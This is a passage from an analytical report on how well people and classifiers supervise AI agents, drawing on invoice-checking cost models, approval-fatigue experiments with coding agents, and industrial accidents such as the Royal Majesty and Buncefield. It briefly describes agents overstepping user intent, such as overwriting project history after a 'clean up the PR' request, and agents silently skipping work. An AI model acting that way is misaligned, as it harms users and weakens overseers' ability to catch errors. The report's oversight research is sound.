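The first term is the cost of checking, which falls as the interval grows, and the second term is the cost of undiscovered failures, which rises. The total is lowest where the two terms are equal, so setting them equal and solving for *T* gives the second line. Process plant operators face a similar trade-off when they schedule proof tests, which show whether a normally idle safety device still works.

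Suppose the agent handles ten invoices a day, with *c* = 10 and *h* = 5. The owner from the previous section who noticed all eight skipped invoices estimated the failure rate at about 4.5%, and the owner who noticed only one estimated it at about 1.0%.

```
estimate 9/202:  λ = 0.446 a day,  T = √(20 / (0.446 × 5)) = 3.0 days
estimate 2/202:  λ = 0.099 a day,  T = √(20 / (0.099 × 5)) = 6.4 days
```

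The second owner checks less than half as often. At the true failure rate of 4%, the best interval is 3.2 days. The second owner is therefore complacent by this report's definition, even though they drew a sensible conclusion from the failures they knew about. The next table shows the cost of different intervals at the true rate.

| Days between checks | Cost of checks per day | Cost of undiscovered failures per day | Total |
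|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $11.00 |
| 3.2 | $3.13 | $3.20 | $6.33 |
| 6.4 | $1.56 | $6.40 | $7.96 |
| 14 | $0.71 | $14.00 | $14.71 |

Doubling the best interval raises the total cost by only about a quarter, and checking every day costs more than checking once a week. An error in the estimated failure rate does limited damage because the interval depends on the square root of that rate. An owner who believes the agent is four times as reliable as it is will only double the interval. If skipped invoices are the only thing that can go wrong, hiding most of them from the owner does fairly modest harm.

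Rare wrong actions can make it worth checking more often. Suppose the agent also sends one payment in 1,000 to the wrong supplier, and each mistake costs $100 for every day it goes undiscovered, perhaps because the money becomes harder to recover. This happens about once every 100 days, which adds an average of $1 to the $2 in *λh*. If a check reveals both kinds of failure, the best interval falls to 2.6 days, at a total cost of $7.75 a day. An owner who has never seen a wrong payment and still checks every 6.4 days pays $11.16 a day, or 44% more.

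This example supports part of the claim about agents. Owners decide how often to check based on the failures they have seen, and that interval determines how long a failure they have never seen, such as a wrong payment, goes undiscovered. But the example assumes that harm grows steadily with time. If a fraudster empties the receiving account within an hour, checking after three days is hardly better than checking after six. The owner would have to prevent that payment in advance.

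### When fewer checks lower the estimate again

An owner who checks an agent less may find fewer problems, mistake the drop for an improvement, and check even less (see the previous section). Whether this happens depends on how much work each check covers.

The formula assumes that each check covers everything since the last one. In that case there is no loop, because a longer interval only delays the discovery of failures. If the owner who estimates a failure rate of 1.0% compares the full bank statement with all the invoices every 6.4 days, each check will reveal about 2.6 skipped invoices. The owner will soon realize that the estimate was too low and shorten the interval.

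Suppose instead that each check covers only that day's ten invoices, and that supplier complaints again reveal one in ten of the failures on other days. To estimate the failure rate, the owner divides the failures noticed by all the invoices the agent handled. The owner keeps using the formula, although the checks no longer reveal every failure. The table shows average results, ignoring chance variation, for an owner who starts by checking daily and calculates a new interval after a long period at each one.

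| Days between checks | Failures noticed | Estimated failure rate | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4.0% | 3.2 days |
| 3.2 | 38% | 1.5% | 5.1 days |
| 5.1 | 28% | 1.1% | 6.0 days |
| 6.0 | 25% | 1.0% | 6.3 days |

The agent fails 4% of the time throughout. The owner's first estimate is correct and falls only because the owner acts on it by checking less. The inspection interval settles at about 6.5 days, and the owner notices 24% of failures. Without complaints from suppliers, the interval would settle at ten days, and the owner would notice 10%.

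The square root that limits the damage from a wrong estimate also slows the loop and eventually stops it. A fourfold fall in the estimate only doubles the interval, so each step is smaller than the one before. An owner who followed the formula would never stop checking. If quiet failures do make people stop checking entirely, something besides a mistaken estimate must contribute, such as competing work or a feeling that checking is now the agent's job. The simulator experiments provide evidence for both.

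The loop may help explain why, in Skitka's first experiment, students who thought the aid often failed tended to make fewer errors. Students who looked at the gauges would have seen the aid fail and had reason to keep looking, while the others would have seen little to worry them. But Skitka asked students to estimate the aid's failure rate only at the end, so her data cannot show whether their belief that it often failed came before or after their low error rate.

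### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a cable.

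The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston, with an autopilot keeping it on a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver lost the satellite signals and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. Dead reckoning does not account for wind or current pushing the ship sideways. Over more than 33 hours, wind and sea carried the ship steadily westward, by an average of about half a mile an hour.

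The receiver did signal the change, in four ways:

- It gave a series of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm, that lasted one second in total.
- It continuously showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches across. The watch officers knew what these meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen them.
- It marked the positions it sent to the autopilot as invalid. The autopilot's programming did not take account of this mark.
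- It closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

The autopilot had its own alarm, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 meters from the position the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed measurements, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound.

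Past experience probably made the officers trust this silence more. They had seen the GPS give bad positions before, during episodes they called "chopping". They could usually recognize these because the map on the radar screen moved erratically and the position alarm sounded. Since the failures they had noticed were conspicuous, they had reason to expect that any other failure would be too. The NTSB concluded that they probably saw no need to doubt the GPS on a voyage with no chopping and no alarm.

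The crew was still checking: the officers marked the ship's position on a chart every hour, and the captain called or visited the bridge several times during each watch. But the officers took the hourly positions from the GPS, so the chart would agree with the GPS even when the GPS was wrong. Marking the chart every half hour would have been no more useful. An owner who checks an agent only by reading its summaries has the same problem, because the agent writes the summaries.

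The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which finds a position independently of GPS, using radio stations on land. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems twice on the last afternoon and found them about a mile apart. But the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them, because anyone doing so could hardly have missed a gap that was growing by the hour. The officer on the final watch said that he used Loran-C only as a backup in case the GPS failed, a policy that works only if a GPS failure is obvious.

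On the last evening, the officers also explained away or ignored evidence from outside the bridge. The chief officer expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, and one appeared on the radar at about the right time and place. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. He could not see it in the glare of the setting sun, and he relied on the GPS to confirm what it was.

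The second officer, who took over at eight o'clock, never found the next buoy. He told the captain he had seen it, later explaining that he had checked the GPS and the ship was on track. Lookouts reported red lights not normally visible from the correct lane, and then blue and white water directly ahead, but he acknowledged the reports without acting on them.

The second officer's lookouts had described the contrary evidence to him, and he still trusted the GPS, which does not fit Skitka's conclusion that people simply fail to look. Unlike the students, whose written scenarios stated exactly how reliable each source was, he had only his own experience, in which the GPS had been right far more often than a puzzling light on the horizon had meant danger.

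The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, but it also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to respond to the warning signs. Moray objected that calling operators "complacent" blames them for faults in their tools. That objection applies here, because better design could have prevented the accident without extra vigilance. An alarm on the unused switch would have sounded on the first afternoon, when the ship still had more than a day of open sea ahead.

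Another safeguard, the ship's depth alarm, failed because of its setting. The crew normally set it to sound when there was less than three meters of water under the keel. On this voyage they had left it at zero, the setting used in harbors to keep it from sounding continuously. Set to three meters, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the ship hit the shoal.

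## Whether people catch rare wrong actions

Checking an agent's work limits the damage from a wrong action only if the person checking notices it. In the invoice example, only one payment in 1,000, or about one every 100 days, goes to the wrong supplier. Experiments on visual search show that people are bad at finding things this rare. People who approve coding agents' commands also miss dangerous ones, though partly for other reasons.

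### The low-prevalence effect

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for targets in images somewhat like luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target.

Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep correctly answering "no target" give up each search sooner. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often saw the target only after pressing the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, food, clothing and birds. Half the participants could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

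| Displays containing a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When tools were rarest, people who could correct their answers missed 27% of them at first and 10% after corrections. People who could not make corrections slowed down after missing a tool, although nobody had told them about the mistake. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity mostly makes people answer too fast.

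Other experiments suggest that haste isn't the whole explanation. When Wolfe's group penalized very fast answers, people slowed down but still missed many targets. Fleck and Mitroff replied that watching their own speed may have distracted the participants. Wolfe and Van Wert then put a target in 98% of simulated bags, in a study whose abstract Schneier quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. People reported more targets that were not there. If repeating an answer makes people hasty, they should also have given their frequent "target" answers faster, but they did not.

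Wolfe and Van Wert's explanation is that rarity changes how much evidence people want before they report a target. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze yes-or-no decisions, separates this criterion from sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from everything else:

```
sensitivity  d′ =  z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
criterion    c  =  −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]
```

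Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *c* means the person demands more evidence. The next table applies the formulas to the average results of Fleck and Mitroff's participants who could not make corrections.

| Displays containing a tool | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
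| 10% | 81% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 69% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

These figures suggest that people could recognize a tool equally well at every prevalence but became more reluctant to report one. But a shifted criterion cannot explain the corrections, because people who simply became more willing to report a tool would also raise more false alarms, and those who made corrections had a false-alarm rate of only 0.03% when tools were rarest. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, at least for quick searches like these.

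*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one. This threshold, called the criterion, rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, which is a very large effect. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. The average may overstate the true effect on the criterion, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which can happen when striking results are more likely to be published.

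Demanding more evidence when problems are rare is often sensible. A person who wants to keep the total cost of errors low should report a problem when

```
evidence ratio  >  (cases without a problem / cases with one)
                   × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)
```

The evidence ratio is how many times more likely the person's observations are if there is a problem than if there isn't. If a false alarm and a missed problem cost the same, the threshold is 1 when half of the cases are bad, 99 when 1% are, and 999 for the owner looking for one wrong payment in 1,000. But if querying a good payment wastes $5 of the owner's time and missing a bad one loses $5,000, the owner's threshold falls to about 1. The owner should then query payments as readily as if half of them were wrong and both errors cost the same. An owner who considers only how rare wrong payments are will let too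 many of them through.

### Wandering minds and trained eyes

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose another cause. They analyzed data from 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else.

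People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, knowing how rare the target was barely improved the researchers' predictions once they knew whether someone's mind had wandered. The researchers conclude that mind wandering explains much of the low-prevalence effect but probably not all of it. But Fleck and Mitroff found that people often realize without being told that they have missed a target, and realizing this may make them more inclined to say that their mind had wandered.

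Training does not seem to fully protect people from missing rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe studied specialists who read mammograms in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the specialists missed 30% of the cancers when the images came up in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers when the researchers made cancer common. Hasty key presses are unlikely to explain these misses, since Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. But Fleck and Mitroff also cite a 2003 study in which prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected disease.

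How rare each kind of target is matters, as well as how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

An owner who knows that the agent skips 4% of invoices might therefore look for missing payments and overlook the one payment in 1,000 that goes to the wrong supplier. This is the outcome that the claim about agents predicts, but it would have a different cause. The owner would check as much as before, but the frequent failures would have directed their attention to the wrong problem.

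But the experiments may exaggerate how often an owner would miss a wrong action. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the criterion shifted more when people were told after every trial whether they had been right. Most of this feedback confirmed that there was no target, which probably strengthened people's expectation of finding none. Caruso and colleagues also cite a road-hazard study in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only with such feedback. An owner who reads a list of payments gets no independent confirmation that each one was right, although an agent's note of "matched and paid" beside every line might have an effect similar to feedback.

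The method of checking matters too. The task in the search experiments resembles an owner scanning a list of suppliers by eye. A spreadsheet that compares every account number with the one on file works the same way on the thousandth payment as on the first.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Coding agents provide a more direct test because many ask the user to approve commands one at a time. After enough requests, users may stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

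*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports an experiment on whether people catch rare wrong actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the dangerous command.

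The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The rest of this table follows from how often the two disagreed, which Anthropic also reports.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
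| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers would have added almost nothing to the classifier, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Anthropic does not say how it chose when each command appeared. If the people who got through 50 prompts tended to be those who clicked fastest, fatigue caused only part of the difference.

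Fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They were not working on their own code and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. An owner would have more reason to read a request to spend the firm's money. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we cannot calculate their sensitivity and criterion. It is therefore unclear whether they failed to recognize the danger or noticed something odd and approved the commands anyway.

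Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans a week after explaining the change. To support the change, it also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm in ordinary use. Outside firms working with Anthropic staged attacks on agents running in auto mode, and few succeeded.

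The classifier did somewhat worse on a small set of real incidents than on the staged commands. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it allowed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. An invoice agent's classifier could similarly treat "pay what we owe" as permission to pay an account the owner has never approved.

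That earlier post says auto mode is arguably a step backward for people who review every action carefully, and the August post still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment showed that the classifier beat paid testers clicking through prompts, but it did not compare the classifier with an owner who reviews actions carefully.

### Commands and plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. It takes this as a sign that people approve prompts by reflex and examine plans more carefully.

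A high approval rate alone does not show poor review, because if 99% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. The better evidence is that most testers approved a command chosen to be dangerous. Similarly, users may reject a plan that contains no mistake because they prefer another approach or have thought of something to add. To find out whether people catch more errors by reviewing plans or individual commands, researchers would have to plant the same error in both and compare how often people catch it.

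There are still reasons to expect people to review plans better than commands. A plan comes once per task and describes the work in words the user understands, while a command may be a line of code whose purpose depends on the ten lines before it. Suppose an invoice agent plans to "change Northgate's bank details, then pay its March invoice". An owner who spoke to Northgate yesterday may know that it has not changed banks. That owner could easily approve the eighth of ten payment requests without comparing the account number with an old invoice.

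Some errors arise only when the agent carries out an approved plan. For example, the owner may approve a plan to pay Northgate Supplies, and the agent may then select the account of Northgate Holdings. To catch this error, the owner would need to see the actual payment, either before it goes out or in a record afterward.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, then ask for approval only for risky actions. It also advises teams to review what the agent did as well as the code it produced. Only 20% of the developers in the study logged or audited their agents' actions.

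By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or had told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the permission requests that users had not turned off.

### Do experienced users supervise less?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) suggests that users don't simply stop paying attention over time. It covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

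| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved all actions automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets the figures as showing that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts more emphasis on how small the increase in interventions is, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

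Users who had become complacent would let more wrong actions through, while users who had become selective would ignore harmless steps and still catch at least as many wrong ones. Telling the two apart requires knowing what share of wrong actions users stopped, which cannot be worked out from the number of interruptions.

Part of the increase could come from the change in settings. A new user can stop a bad action by refusing a prompt, which does not count as an interruption. Once the user has turned on automatic approval, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent. A rough calculation shows whether the extra interruptions make up for the lost refusals. Suppose that users refuse 3% of prompts, as in Anthropic's August figures, and see *p* prompts per turn unless they have turned on automatic approval:

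```
refusals lost per 100 turns        =  (40% − 20%) × 100 × p × 3%  =  0.6p
interruptions gained per 100 turns =  9 − 5                       =  4
break-even                         =  4 / 0.6                     ≈  7 prompts per turn
```

Experienced users step in more often overall if there are fewer than about seven prompts per turn. Most turns probably have fewer, since the median turn lasts only about 45 seconds. This supports the idea that experienced users are still watching, although the 3% figure comes from a later period and may not apply equally to both groups.

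Users can interrupt an agent more often and still catch a smaller share of its errors. Experienced users may attempt harder work, on which the agent goes wrong more often. If the agent makes a mistake in 10 of a new user's 100 turns and the user interrupts five of them, the user has caught half. If it makes a mistake in 30 of an experienced user's 100 turns and the user interrupts nine of them, the user has caught 30%. Some interruptions also have nothing to do with errors, as when a user adds a detail or has a better idea.

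The two groups may also contain different kinds of people. Someone would have to start about five sessions a day to complete 750 in the roughly five months the data cover. People who use an agent this heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning.

Anthropic's data on its own staff raise the same problem. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop could be a reasonable response to a better agent, but it could also happen if staff became careless, and the figures do not include mistakes that nobody noticed.

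Data from companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models are less consistent with selective supervision. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer. A model classified each action on its own, so it could have missed a person who reviewed the work later.

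Some users describe supervising selectively. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto uses auto mode for most work but verifies each action by hand when the agent can change live systems. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, does the same when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so their accounts do not show how common such care is. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that developers who watch and interrupt their agents review approval requests less closely.

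The figures on interruptions come from interactive sessions, where users could step in. Zhou once left an agent running from ten in the evening until five in the morning, by which time it had prepared three proposed code changes. If it had done something wrong while he was in bed, he could not have interrupted it.

### Too many prompts or a long silence

A person can stop paying attention because an agent asks for approval too often, which is called approval fatigue, or because nothing has seemed to need attention for a long time. The claim about unattended agents depends on the second cause, since an owner who receives a positive summary every morning has no requests to approve.

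Reducing the number of prompts helps with fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a safeguard that refers 500 actions a day to a person may be less safe than one that refers five, because each routine request uses up attention that the person will need for a dangerous one. The paper supports this argument with a mathematical model applied to scored agent actions and does not test it on people.

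Vorwerck also reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. A classifier makes dangerous actions rarer among the commands that run. If one command in 200 is dangerous and the classifier blocks 89% of these, only about one in 1,800 of the commands that get through will be dangerous. The search experiments suggest that someone who reads through those commands afterward would miss a larger share of the dangerous ones because they are rarer.

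The firm would still be better off with the classifier. Out of ten dangerous commands, reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would let through between eight and nine, while the classifier would let through about one even if nobody reviewed its decisions. People's reduced attention is a reason not to rely on them to catch the one the classifier misses, but it doesn't justify bringing back the prompts.

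Laboratory evidence that uneventful periods reduce attention comes from the flight simulators described earlier and from studies of vigilance, in which people wait for an occasional signal. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in a vigilance experiment is brief, so a person who looks away may never see it. In medical screening, the image stays on the display until the reader moves on. An agent's payment record also stays available, possibly for months. But a radiologist is shown each image as part of the job, whereas the owner has to decide to open the record. The search experiments didn't measure whether people would choose to look, because participants had to give an answer for every display.

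### Experiments with people supervising agents

Two experiments published in 2026 looked at how well people find agents' errors once they are already checking. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of displaying what an agent had done while operating a computer for the user, for example to book museum tickets. The 12 participants found errors faster with the display than without it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had been right. Both effects are uncertain because the sample was so small. A clearer record of payments might likewise help the owner find a wrong payment quickly, but make an owner who misses one more confident that nothing is wrong.

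The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows that people can miss errors even when they are not rare. Each participant faced about two silent defects, and overall, participants missed most of these defects. Some ran general checks that could not reveal the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. Checking the agent more often would not have helped them unless they had also changed what they checked.

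Participants readily noticed defects that made the supplied tests fail. Interviews the researchers held beforehand suggest that such visible failures also affect how people check later work. One person said they looked closely at an agent's work only when something was not working. Another said that an AI system's reference to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. This agrees with the experiments on warning systems, in which people who saw an aid miss a problem relied less on its silence. Dissanayake and colleagues could not tell from the interviews how long the extra care lasts.

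People may also lose the knowledge they need to recognize an error. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this idea to agents. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty". An owner who has not paid a bill by hand for a year may no longer remember which bank a supplier uses, and could then read a wrong account number without noticing the error.

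Neither experiment tested what happens after an agent has appeared to work well for weeks. A suitable test would let people use an agent for their own work for that long, with few requests for approval. The agent would silently skip some tasks, and researchers would tell only half of the users about these failures. They would then plant one harmless wrong action and record who opened the log and, of those, who noticed the error. Planting targets is an established method in visual search. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* uses it to help people find rare targets. With agents, it could serve as a safeguard as well as a measurement.

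## How process plants handle silent failures and too many alarms

Safety equipment at chemical plants and fuel depots may sit idle for years and can break in that time without anyone noticing, so engineers routinely test it by simulating the emergencies it is meant to handle. Alarms can also sound so often that operators cannot deal with them. A silent failure led to an explosion at Buncefield in England in 2005, and a flood of alarms preceded one at Milford Haven in Wales in 1994.

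### Failure on demand and spurious trips

A safety system for a fuel tank might consist of a sensor near the top, a controller that reads its signal, and a valve that cuts off the flow. Engineers use the term "demand" for an event that requires the system to act. A failure on demand occurs if the fuel reaches the sensor and the valve stays open, while a spurious trip occurs if the valve closes when the tank is half empty.

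A spurious trip stops the flow, so everyone notices it, but a dead sensor looks just like a working sensor that has detected nothing. In *TPK4120*, a summary of lectures on reliability, Vatn (2022) separates dangerous failures that an automatic self-test soon detects from those that only a proof test or a real demand reveals.

Failure on demand in a plant corresponds to silent inaction in an agent. A spurious trip is a wrong action, but unlike an agent's payment to the wrong supplier, it is one nobody can overlook.

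Adding a second sensor can reduce either error, depending on how the controller combines the signals. In "one out of two" voting, either sensor can stop the flow. The system still works if one sensor is dead, but a false signal from either causes a spurious trip. In "two out of two" voting, both sensors must signal a stop. One false signal can't stop the flow, but one dead sensor prevents the system from stopping it when it should.

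PTQ (2024), a trade magazine, describes one-out-of-two voting, in which either of two sensors can stop the flow, as much better than a single sensor at stopping it when needed but not much better at avoiding false stops. This understates the drawback, because two such sensors will produce about twice as many false stops as one. A firm faces a similar choice if it uses two programs to approve each payment. If both must agree, it will pay the wrong supplier less often but leave more valid invoices unpaid.

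### The mathematics of hidden failure

Suppose a device develops hidden failures at an average rate of *λ* per year, and an engineer tests it every *T* years.

1. Just after a test, the device works.
2. At time *t* after the test, the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−*λt*), which is close to *λt* when *λt* is small.
3. The chance therefore rises in nearly a straight line, from zero to *λT* just before the next test. Its average is half of *λT*.

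```
average chance of failure on demand  ≈  λT/2

λ = 0.1 a year, yearly test:    0.1 × 1 / 2       =  5%
λ = 0.1 a year, monthly test:   0.1 × (1/12) / 2  ≈  0.4%
```

The device breaks about once in ten years in both cases, but monthly testing makes it more dependable because it spends less time broken. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts these systems into four levels by their chance of failure on demand. The lowest level covers 1% to 10% and the next covers 0.1% to 1%, so on this measure monthly testing moves the device up a level without changing the hardware.

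The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The failure rate stays constant, so the device does not become more likely to fail as it ages.
- Each test reveals every hidden failure, and the engineer leaves the device as good as new.
- Testing and repair take no time.
- *λT* is small. For the yearly test it is 0.1, and the exact answer is 4.8% instead of 5%.
- Demands are no more likely when the device is broken. A lightning strike that both disrupts the plant and destroys the sensor would break this assumption.

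The fuller formula in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) includes repair time. If the plant keeps running during a three-day repair, the result for monthly testing rises from about 0.4% to 0.5%.

The same method shows the effect of voting. The table uses Vatn's approximations for identical sensors tested at the same time, with *λT* = 0.1. The last column assumes that each sensor also gives a false signal once in ten years.

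| Arrangement | Chance of failure on demand | Result | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | *λT*/2 | 5% | One in 10 years |
| One out of two | (*λT*)²/3 | 0.3% | One in 5 years |
| Two out of two | *λT* | 10% | Only if both err together |
| Two out of three | (*λT*)² | 1% | Only if two err together |

A third sensor thus reduces both errors compared with a single one, at the cost of more equipment to buy and test.

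When two sensors are tested on the same day, both are most likely to be dead just before the next test. If the engineer instead tests one halfway between the other's tests, the chance that both are dead falls by 38%, from 0.33% to 0.21%.

These figures assume that the sensors fail independently, but a design fault or a careless repair can disable both sensors. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, the chance that one-out-of-two voting fails rises from 0.33% to 0.77%.

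### Buncefield: two safeguards that did not work

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering gasoline to Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire. *Buncefield* (2011), the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, the two British agencies that jointly regulate major industrial hazards, describes two safeguards against overfilling. A gauge displayed the fuel level in the control room and had three alarms at successively higher levels. An independent switch, set above all three levels, was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the pipeline valves.

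At 3:05 in the morning, the tank's level gauge stuck, and the screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. All three alarms depended on the gauge's reading, which stayed below their thresholds, so none could sound. The independent switch did not respond either.

Gasoline began spilling from the roof vents at 5:37, and a cloud of vapor spread to about 360 meters across. Tanker drivers and people outside the depot noticed the cloud and alerted the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapor. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died. The fire lasted five days.

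The switch failed for want of a padlock. It had a lever for testing, with three positions:

- Raised, it simulated a full tank and set off the alarm.
- Horizontal, it left the switch ready to work.
- Lowered, it disabled the switch. This position was useful only on tanks where the same model of switch detected low levels.

The padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not made this clear, and the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, seems to have thought the padlock only prevented tampering. Motherwell installed the switch without it, so the lever could be left lowered after a test or drop later.

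The formula for hidden failure assumes that a test leaves the device in working order. At Buncefield, the test could show that the alarm worked and then leave the switch disabled. Testing more often would have created more chances to leave it disabled. TAV later added a pin that stopped the lever from going below horizontal, so the switch no longer depended on someone remembering to fit a padlock.

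### How the staff adapted to the gauge

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called Motherwell, which never found out why it was sticking.

The supervisors had doubts about the equipment. They brought a small alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind themselves when tanks were nearly full, and one of them asked for a backup high-level switch. But they relied on the gauge's alarms to decide when to act. Because storage space was short, they sometimes let the fuel rise past the "high" alarm, and occasionally past the "high-high" alarm.

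In the experiments on warning systems, people who saw the system miss failures checked the gauges more often themselves. The Buncefield supervisors had seen the gauge fail, but they had little else to check. They could not see the flow rate in the pipeline that fed Tank 912, or even whether fuel was flowing. Their single screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and on the night of the accident the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack.

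They also had no shared record of the problem. The 14 failures did not appear in the defects log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. If one of the eight supervisors dealt with each failure, they saw fewer than two each on average, so each could have underestimated the failure rate even though somebody noticed every failure. Because the fix was quick, they also had less reason to write anything down. The same could happen in a firm where several employees share an agent and each restarts it when it stalls.

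The supervisors were working 12-hour shifts, sometimes up to 84 hours a week, and an emergency stop button on their screen had never been connected. The judge who sentenced the companies involved referred to "a more-or-less complacent approach" to safety, but as with the Royal Majesty, blaming complacency alone would leave out the equipment and the management.

The two safeguards also gave less protection than they seemed to. The depot depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was frequently disabled. Motherwell worked on both devices, and the depot's poor fault records affected both. The calculation, which assumes that sensors fail independently, would therefore have been too optimistic even with the correct failure rate for each device.

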